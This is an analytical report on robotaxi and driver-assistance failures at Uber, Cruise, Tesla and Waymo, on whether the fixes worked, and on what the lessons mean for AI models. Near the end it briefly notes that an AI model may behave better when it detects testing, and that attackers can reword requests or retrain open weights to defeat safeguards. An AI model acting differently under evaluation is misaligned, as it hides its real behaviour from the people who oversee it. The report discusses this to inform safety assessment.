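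The commentary *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out that every developer has to decide what a car should brake for, and that a car that brakes for less gives a smoother ride. The same change can reduce false alarms and please an important passenger, so we can't infer the motive from the change alone. Business Insider wrote only that a wish to please the boss may have played a part.

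Uber's admissions are firmer evidence. In its safety report, Uber acknowledged that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives", Business Insider reported. If managers judge a programme by how far its cars travel without human help, a safety driver may hesitate to take the wheel. Employees also complained of bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said only a few people had received them and it had since ended them. Khosrowshahi told staff that the company was partly at fault, according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, but this was not an admission that it had rushed.

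The move to one safety driver is the clearest link between growth and a lost safeguard, because Uber told the NTSB that it let the company run more cars. Uber's total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash. Some employees had warned managers that a person alone might stop paying attention. Uber replied that the second person's role had been to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe. It also said it had made the decision before Khosrowshahi arrived, according to a news report reposted by techyes (2019). If so, a wish for more test miles could still explain the decision, but his ride could not.

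In November 2017, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development, which fits less well with a rush to launch.

### Cruise's expansion

Cruise was much closer to a full commercial service. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge the public for driverless rides in San Francisco. City emergency crews had already complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and getting in the way at emergency scenes, according to Koopman. A week after the approval, a Cruise car drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its siren and lights on. The DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet.

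Cruise kept expanding as far as that limit allowed and planned to launch in Los Angeles and other cities. It did not pause its service after the dragging on 2 October. Its leaders pointed to its overall safety record and called the event extremely rare.

Koopman argues that Cruise prioritized driverless deployment over keeping a safety driver in cars whose technology was still in development. A person in the car could have shut the system down before it dragged the woman, and then called emergency services. He is probably right that a safety driver would have prevented the dragging, since the car had already stopped and the driver would have felt the impact. His claim about Cruise's priorities is less certain, because he inferred it from what the company did, and neither report that Cruise commissioned examined whether haste had affected the car's design.

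Expansion may also have had an indirect effect, because more robotaxis meant more blocked streets and more complaints. If Koopman's guess about why Cruise's cars pulled over after a crash is correct, some of the pressure on the engineers came from the public.

Koopman argues more broadly in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that a company will always rank its own survival above its internal safety goals, and that the penalty for cutting corners may not come until after the next round of funding. Cruise promised on its website in June 2023 that safety "never takes a backseat", which he considers a promise no business can keep. His argument explains how pressure could weaken safety without anyone choosing to be reckless, but it is not evidence about any particular decision at Cruise.

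### Why nobody outside Uber checked its plans

Uber had moved its tests to Arizona, which imposed very few requirements on them. In December 2016, regulators stopped Uber's tests in San Francisco after people saw its cars running red lights (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). The next day, Uber trucked its cars to Arizona and thanked the state's governor for his support (Kokalitcheva, 2016). A company document later listed a "favorable regulatory environment" among the reasons for testing around Phoenix, according to the Times text reposted in Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*.

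Arizona's 2015 order on self-driving cars told state agencies to support testing. It required someone who could direct the car if necessary, but it did not require an application or a safety plan. The order also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*. A member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without adding much safety. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies testing cars.

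A new Arizona order took effect on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, although the state had no process for checking the statements. Companies that tested with a person in the car did not have to submit anything. In effect, Arizona treated the safety driver as enough protection and never asked how a company would keep that driver alert.

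The federal government provided little oversight. NHTSA's guidance listed 12 areas of safety and invited companies to describe their approach to each in a self-assessment, but they could decline, and the agency did not evaluate the answers. The guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring a driver's attention was reasonable. Uber submitted its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

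A review might have helped, because an official who asked how Uber checked on its drivers would have learned that it seldom did. But the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work. In California, Cruise had the state's permission to drive without anyone in the car, and its robotaxi still dragged a pedestrian. California's system did let the DMV cut Cruise's fleet after the earlier, less serious collision with a fire engine.

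### Would slower companies have avoided the crashes?

Uber would probably have kept two people in each car if it had not wanted to run more cars. With less pressure to deploy, it might also have kept Volvo's emergency braking on, since the two companies resolved the technical conflicts after testing stopped. But no public document shows that a deadline led Uber to switch that system off instead of fixing the conflicts first. The evidence about why Uber wrote its own braking rules as it did is mixed, and a team in less of a hurry could have written the same rules if it was equally worried about false alarms.

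Time pressure is a poor explanation for the unwatched cabin video. Uber had 16 supervisors in Tempe for 254 safety drivers, or about 16 drivers each. A supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video per driver each week in less than three hours. Even a company in a hurry could have found the time for that, so the lapse looks more like neglect.

A robotaxi service is meant to run without safety drivers, so the question for Cruise is when it could safely remove them. Nobody has published Cruise's reasons for choosing the date it did. Extra months of testing might not have exposed the flaw in the cars' stopping rules, since employees thought a crash like this one was unrealistic even after it had happened. A formal search for hazards would have been more likely to find the flaw.

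Other companies put a second person in the car, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), and Fortune (2019) named Cruise as one of them. Competition therefore did not force Uber to use only one person. But not every rival always used two. Gizmodo describes a 2018 Waymo crash in which the only safety driver had fallen asleep. It also describes a 2011 incident at Google in which the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who later led Uber's self-driving unit, changed a car's software so that he could take it on forbidden routes. By the end of the trip, another car had spun off the road and a colleague had suffered a serious spinal injury.

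A rival's clean record is weak evidence because deaths are rare. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. A company whose cars were ten times as deadly would still have about a 70% chance of killing nobody in three million miles, the distance Uber's cars covered. Waymo is a closer match for Cruise, since it worked in the same city and received permission to charge fares at the same time. It had no comparable crash there, but that is weak evidence for the same reason. Waymo may also have been under less pressure because it started with a technical lead.

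Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Business Insider interviewed Uber's employees after the crash, when they knew which complaints would seem important. Documents written beforehand, such as Miller's email and the engineers' message about braking, are more reliable, but reporters chose which of them to publish. Nobody knows how many similar warnings Uber or its rivals received that weren't followed by a crash. Miller's email arrived only five days before the crash, which was too late for new training, though Uber could have grounded the cars.

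Gizmodo called the crash "entirely predictable", and Landsberg thought everything about it was predictable except the time and place. That is a fair description of the hazard, because Uber was already training its drivers to expect jaywalkers. But it overstates how predictable this particular crash was, since several failures had to coincide.

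## Did the fixes made after the crashes work?

Nobody has publicly shown that any of the main fixes worked. Uber and Cruise gave up developing robotaxis before their repaired software had driven far enough to show whether the fixes worked. Tesla and Waymo kept their cars on the road, and NHTSA found similar incidents in cars that had received the updates.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed most of the features that the NTSB went on to criticise:

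| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On, after Uber changed its own radars' frequency |
| Action suppression | One second | None |
| Braking only to soften a crash | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Movement history when an object's label changes | Discarded | Kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | May have the goal of crossing |
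| People in the car | One | Two |
| Limit on driving time | Ten hours | Four hours a shift, with a break after two |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also fitted a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. The supervisor then reviews the video. Such a camera would probably have caught the Tempe driver's longest look down, one lap before the crash. The NTSB concluded only that the camera and the second person began to address Uber's poor oversight.

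Uber set up a safety department independent of the development team and let any employee ask for testing to stop. In May 2019 it told investigators that a full safety management system would take four to five years. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, so Uber never ran the finished system.

When the NTSB published its report, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. Limiting the cars to 25 mph was probably the most dependable change, because a car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, however its software classifies the object ahead. But the limit also made the other changes hard to judge. Uber said that dropping action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but its evidence covered only driving at up to 25 mph. The limit also slowed the collection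 of evidence about fatal crashes, since one person could cover at most 100 miles in a four-hour shift and the fleet had driven about three million miles before its first fatal crash.

### Why replaying the crash proves little

Uber recreated the Tempe crash in a simulator and ran it with software from September 2018. The simulated car classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the moment of the original impact. It predicted she would cross its path, began braking more than four seconds before that moment, and avoided her.

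Failing this test would have been a clear reason not to resume, but passing it is weak evidence that the software would avoid a different crash. Uber's engineers had changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the simulation tested that change on the crash that had prompted it. The next pedestrian might be in a wheelchair or step out from behind a parked van, and the software might mislabel that person in some new way. The simulation also used the woman's known positions, and the NTSB does not say how closely it reproduced the sensor readings that had led the original software to mislabel her.

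The replay barely tested the new emergency rules either. A car travelling at 44 mph that starts braking four seconds from a collision needs only about a quarter of a g to stop, well within ordinary braking, so the simulated car never reached the point where action suppression would have mattered.

Volvo's simulation of its own brakes was somewhat better in this respect, because its engineers varied the woman's approach. A stronger test would use crossings that someone else had chosen and the developer's engineers had never seen, and would also count how often the car braked unnecessarily. The NTSB relied on more than the replay. It concluded that the changes reduced the risk of testing because they added a layer of safety redundancy, notably Volvo's brakes, which Thatcham and Euro NCAP had tested independently.

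### Cruise closed before its fix faced a test

Cruise's November 2023 recall changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like the one in San Francisco. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that estimate is right, a fleet without the update would still have about a 5% chance of driving three times that far (30 million to 300 million miles) without a repeat. A few months without such a collision would therefore not have shown that the update worked.

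Cruise's software fix was never tested in the driverless service it was written for. Cruise returned to the roads in 2024, starting in Phoenix, but with people at the wheel. Because they could stop the car themselves, these drives could not show whether the software would have kept it stopped after a crash without their help. In December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the technology into its driver assistance work.

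### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In its recall of December 2023, Tesla said that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the changes Tesla made in response. These included larger warnings on some models, closer monitoring of drivers just after they switched Autopilot on and as they approached traffic controls off the highway, and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Tesla did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, although the NTSB had recommended this in 2017.

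The fifth part dealt with a confusing control. Nudging the steering wheel can cancel the automatic steering but leave cruise control on, so the driver may not realise that nobody is steering. Tesla added a setting that makes a nudge cancel both, which slows the car noticeably. But the setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving.

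NHTSA opened its query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests as reasons. Its staff had found 20 crashes of updated cars:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 9 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 6 |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 5 |

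All three types had appeared in the earlier investigation, so the remedy had not eliminated any of them. NHTSA's testers also covered the cabin camera and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. That result applies only to cars whose camera cannot see the driver, but NHTSA measured it directly rather than relying on Tesla's account.

Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show whether Autopilot became safer unless we also know how far the cars drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked why Tesla had left other updates out of the recall, including one to reduce skidding on wet roads. Such updates make the remedy harder to evaluate, since a later fall in crashes could be due to the updates or the remedy.

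NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome, which would mean the query has been open for more than two and a half years. Tesla's quarterly reports to NHTSA give only the number of installations, so they don't show whether the update works.

NHTSA closed another Tesla investigation, into unexpected braking, in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had issued a software update in early 2022. The Chinese business site TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) gives NHTSA's figures: 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026. Such a steep fall over several years is evidence of a kind the Autopilot recall lacks, though it doesn't prove that the update caused the decline, since owners may simply have stopped complaining.

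### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form companies use to describe a defect. Its software is designed to avoid holding up buses. After a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, it calculated that some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus were in the bus's way, so they drove on.

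| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new release across its fleet |
| 22 September 2025 | First illegal pass that Waymo traces to the defect |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles |

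NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an empty Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove round the front of a school bus and along its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. Waymo knew of 12 citations from police or schools between 25 September and 14 November, but of no collisions.

According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, Waymo told the school district in Austin, Texas, on 5 November that updates were in place. The district, which kept its own count, replied on 20 November that five more incidents had followed. The cars involved may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and took 12 days to finish, so these incidents do not show that it failed. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, but Waymo refused.

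The later incidents are harder to dismiss. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB is investigating, and its preliminary account of the 12 January incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), points to a different cause. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

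The children faced the same danger the recall was meant to address, so a count that left such cases out would make the remedy look better than it was. Waymo could still fairly argue that this was not the defect it had recalled, since a person made the mistake. The incident also shows a weakness in Koopman's proposal to wait for remote staff, who may approve the wrong move. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

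Waymo said every car had the fix by 17 November 2025. When NHTSA announced its query on 9 November 2026, it said most of the incidents it had identified came after that date (Reuters, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The agency will also look for the cause of the later incidents, and it has not concluded that the fix failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received "no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but not conclusive, because schools close for much of the summer and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices it. The first illegal pass on Waymo's own list did not result in a citation.

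NHTSA's statement is also weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix, and the period after the fix was much longer, so most incidents could fall in that period even if they had become rarer. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations work out at roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The same rate for the following year would show whether the fix had helped. But Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate that rate.

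Waymo also said it believes the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This may well be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But it doesn't show whether Waymo fixed the defect, which is NHTSA's question.

### Keeping the cars away from the problem

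When Waymo had no repair ready, it restricted where its cars could go. It did this after a car risked driving into floodwater, and NHTSA had to ask the company for the missing description of a permanent remedy. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software.

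*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which its cars again drove into closed freeway lanes. None caused a collision. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then ended freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It is unclear whether the cars in these incidents had the software that Waymo promised in June.

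A restriction like this is easy to verify because anyone can see whether a robotaxi is on a freeway. It protects people only until the company lifts it, so the company needs its best evidence when it makes that change.

### What makes a fix testable

The school-bus recall is easier to test than the Autopilot recall, mainly because Waymo stated the failure precisely. A camera on a bus can record whether a car moved while the stop arm was out. Tesla said that Autopilot's controls may not prevent misuse, but did not say how much misuse would mean the remedy had failed. It could have promised something measurable, such as a limit on how long a driver could look away before getting a warning.

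To judge a fix, someone also has to know the date by which all the cars had it, or the date each car received it. Otherwise the company and its critics can argue over which incidents count, as the exchange of letters in Austin shows. Someone then has to count every recurrence of the harm after the fix, whatever the cause, and compare the total with the miles driven or the number of buses the cars encountered.

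Evidence that a fix worked is most convincing when it does not depend on the company. Austin's school district could find violations with its own cameras, though only around its own buses. NHTSA could test a Tesla by covering its camera and timing the warnings. Uber's simulation and its statement about false alarms had no independent check.

Counting recurrences can't show whether a fix worked when the failure is as rare as Cruise's, and nobody should wait for another person to end up under a car. An outside laboratory could instead test the fix on a closed course by placing a dummy in front of and beneath the car, in varying positions that the company's engineers did not know in advance.

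## How far can AI models be compared with self-driving cars?

AI developers can learn a good deal from how car companies made mistakes, but much less from the methods for measuring car safety. A robotaxi company can count its crashes and the miles its cars drive. No AI developer has an equally good count of harms or of the occasions when harm could have occurred. Some of the harms people fear most from AI have never happened, so developers have no cases of them to count.

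### Cummings's case for the comparison

The engineer Missy Cummings, who joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in 2021, described the similarities in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She notes that a language model and a car's software both make statistical guesses from training data, one about the next word and the other about the next steering input. Small changes can therefore have large effects. A car may behave differently on the same road when the sun is lower, and a chatbot may answer differently when a user reorders the words of a question.

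Cummings argues that removing the driver moves human error into the code, where it stays hidden until a situation triggers it. Supporters of self-driving cars often cite an NHTSA statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes, but Cummings points out that NHTSA described the driver's error only as the last event in a chain and warned against reading it as the cause. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes support her argument, because both cars were following rules that engineers had written.

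Her example of a surprising error is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. Experts had not predicted it, and by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from Tesla owners. Such complaints about Teslas later fell almost to zero, so a surprising failure is not necessarily permanent.

She also thinks these systems handle uncertainty badly. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi turning left predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius was about to turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The robotaxi stopped in the middle of the junction and the Prius hit it. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into an articulated bus. Its model had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct lidar readings.

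Parts of the article are out of date. Cummings wrote that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information", which is too strong for today's models. She also contrasted a chatbot that produces nonsense with a car that can kill, but AI agents now act autonomously on computer systems.

Self-driving software has become more like frontier AI models. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo once used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians, and has gradually moved to fewer, larger foundation models. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. But this resemblance matters less than it seems to, because the decisive faults in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were in what engineers told the car to do with an uncertain prediction. AI developers also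 have to decide what a system should do when its predictions are uncertain, whatever kind of model they use.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A robotaxi company chooses which streets its cars use and can withdraw from those they handle badly, as Waymo did with freeways. The developer of a general-purpose model can restrict the model's tools but has little control over what people ask it to do. Roads are less predictable than they look. Even after the San Francisco crash had happened, Cruise's employees called it unrealistic. Still, a few weeks of driving will include most of the situations a robotaxi normally encounters. A few weeks of testing could not cover the normal uses of a model that drafts a contract for one user and runs code for the next.

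Crashes are also easier to see, because each happens at a particular time and place and the people hurt usually know the cause. Even so, about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. AI harms can be much harder to trace. Someone who follows a model's bad medical advice may fall ill months later and never connect the two, and a flaw that a model leaves in software may go unnoticed for years, so a developer that hears of few incidents can't tell whether few occurred.

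Tesla's customers misused Autopilot by not paying attention, but hardly any of them wanted to crash. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will keep rewording the request until it works, and may then share the wording with others. A safeguard that fails once in a million ordinary requests could fail every time for a person who has found that wording. A good record in normal use is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will prevent deliberate misuse.

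Identical copies are a problem for cars too, though on a smaller scale. Waymo's school-bus defect reached its whole fleet in one software release, and Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the remote centre. But each car is in one place and does one job. A developer can run a huge number of copies of a model, which can work together on a single task or make the same mistake in thousands of companies on the same day.

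Car regulators rely heavily on fixing defects after release. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix on every affected car, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers could replace the model at least as fast. But if the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can keep using the old version and train it further to remove its safeguards.

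Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do something similar in emissions tests, as investigators revealed in 2015, but an AI model could develop this behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A capable language model processes all the text it is given, including any clues that a situation is artificial. If it behaves better in tests than in use, running more of the same tests won't reveal the problem.

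### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The best-known calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or a chance of 0.0000000109 in any one mile. A fleet with exactly that death rate has a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a death when

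(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for *n*, the number of miles, gives ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

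Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for more common harms:

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such harm to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show it is 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for some harm during the test. It assumes the cars really are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it.

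Counting harms works when they are common enough to happen many times before the system changes. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA attributed to Waymo in late 2025, its fleet would cover 3.9 million miles in two weeks but would need more than two and a half years to cover 275 million. Waymo would install many new software versions in that time, and any of them could add a defect. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it combines the miles from all versions because each version has too few on its own. The overall average is useful, but one bad release could easily go unnoticed in it.

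*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody puts a car on the road without other evidence that it is safe, so the realistic question is how much the miles driven add to that evidence. It still defends simple calculations of this kind because they expose claims of great safety based on very little driving. That seems right, and it means the other evidence matters more as the harm becomes rarer.

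Evidence that AI models won't cause a catastrophe has to come almost entirely from sources other than their track record. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below one in a thousand. Running more copies of a model doesn't shorten that time the way adding cars does, because the copies share the same flaws and a single catastrophe could affect everyone. A short record without a catastrophe isn't reassuring either. If AI models had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 81% chance of getting through two years without one.

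### Waymo's safety record

One company, Waymo, has now driven far enough to compare its rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, at least on city streets. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it calculates a 95% reduction, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

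Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, and Koopman told The New Republic (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*) that it would need a billion miles. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, which is enough to reveal a large difference between Waymo and human drivers but not a small one.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS announcement. It used companies' crash reports but counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all these crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin,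 the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautioned that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

The researchers still depended on Waymo for the mileage data. No other robotaxi company publishes its driverless miles, so the result is good evidence about Waymo but isn't evidence about its competitors.

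Critics have noted several other limitations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that during the study Waymo's cars stayed off freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Waymo has a good reply to this, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Koopman adds that most of the miles were driven in places with good driving conditions.

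The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't work out a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive.

The mix of crash types also differs, which the averages don't show. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo had 48% fewer of these collisions than expected from human drivers, but 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash that falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of what remains. A safer system can therefore still have characteristic failures, which is part of what Cummings warned about. But her statement that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate of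 rear-end collisions does not fit Waymo's injury figures.

### The cost of waiting

If a robotaxi is safer than the driver it replaces, delaying it also leads to deaths. Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, modelled the effect of delay in 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and save 580,000. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any scenario. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company and said that this had not influenced the work.

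The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but two of them are doubtful. The first is that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 10% reduction in the rate of deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, and the RAND researchers conceded that there was no accepted way to measure a car's safety. The second is that people will switch to the new cars in large numbers. The New Republic reported that in 2026 the US had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis among 285 million registered vehicles.

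Kalra added that public anger over one crash could stop the whole industry, and suggested releasing the cars when their safety is somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver's and nearly perfect. Cruise's history partly supports her warning. Its driverless service never recovered from the San Francisco crash, though General Motors said it closed the business because of cost and competition.

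In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier compares two medical analogies for self-driving cars from late 2025. A neurosurgeon argued that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Someone who co-wrote a book on automated driving replied that regulators would halt a drug trial with as many deaths as self-driving cars have caused. The surgeon's argument is statistically stronger, because a trial tests whether patients do worse on the drug than without it. But the pedestrians in Tempe and San Francisco had not agreed to take part in a trial, as patients do.

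Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while accepting the deaths human drivers cause. Waymo's results support his complaint, but they don't justify early deployment by Uber or Cruise, because neither company had comparable evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers.

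### Does AI have a human baseline?

AI models can be compared with self-driving cars for some tasks. If a model reads medical scans or checks code for errors, a developer can give experts the same cases and compare their mistakes with the model's. The argument that delaying deployment can cause harm then applies much as it does to cars, provided that the test cases resemble real ones and the mistakes are about equally serious.

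General-purpose models have no obvious unit of use equivalent to a mile driven. A user might ask for a recipe or try to break into a bank, so the rate of harm per conversation would depend mostly on who was using the model. The useful comparison for misuse is with what the same attacker could have done without the model. There is no human record to compare with a catastrophe caused by an AI system itself.

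The RAND argument also depends on harm coming in small, separate events. Early self-driving cars kill some people, engineers learn from the crashes, and the benefits later outweigh the losses. That reasoning fails when a single event could be too large to recover from, so it can support the early release of a scan-reading model but not of every powerful model.

### Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

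Aviation is another possible comparison, and its oversight is mature. Regulators approve an airliner before it carries passengers, and in the US the NTSB investigates every civil accident. But airliner designs change slowly and engineers understand the physics well. AI companies have more in common with Uber and Cruise, which exposed the public to unfinished software while rivals did the same and regulators were still deciding what to ask for.

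Nuclear power is closer to AI than self-driving cars are in the size of the worst possible accident. Engineers need to know the risk of a meltdown before one happens, so they estimate it by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates and, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto another computer.

The space shuttle program shows how a record of safe flights can mislead. In *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, a former spacecraft test engineer compares general-purpose AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on earlier flights, but NASA took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the seals were good enough. NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1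 in 100. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The miles calculation also shows how little NASA's shuttle record could prove. The shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch, but 24 successes can't rule out a risk of loss as high as one in nine per flight. AI developers could make the same mistake if they treated near misses as proof that their safeguards work. Spaceflight is a poor guide to releasing AI models to the public, though, because only a few astronauts rode on each shuttle and NASA could ground the fleet.

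Of these comparisons, self-driving cars provide the most detailed evidence about competing companies that release imperfect systems into everyday life. They are much less useful for judging dangers that nobody can learn about by trial and error.

### A test for transfer

A crash finding applies to AI if the failure it describes does not depend on roads, vehicles or a measurable crash rate. Readers can test this by describing the failure without mentioning a car, then checking whether an AI developer has the same arrangement.

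Automation complacency applies to AI models as well as cars, because psychologists had found it in other kinds of monitoring long before Uber tested a car. Uber's limit on how abruptly a car may brake doesn't apply to AI models, because it concerns tyres, passengers and the driver behind. Waymo's safety record doesn't apply either, because it is a crash rate and can't support a claim that releasing an AI model early will save lives.

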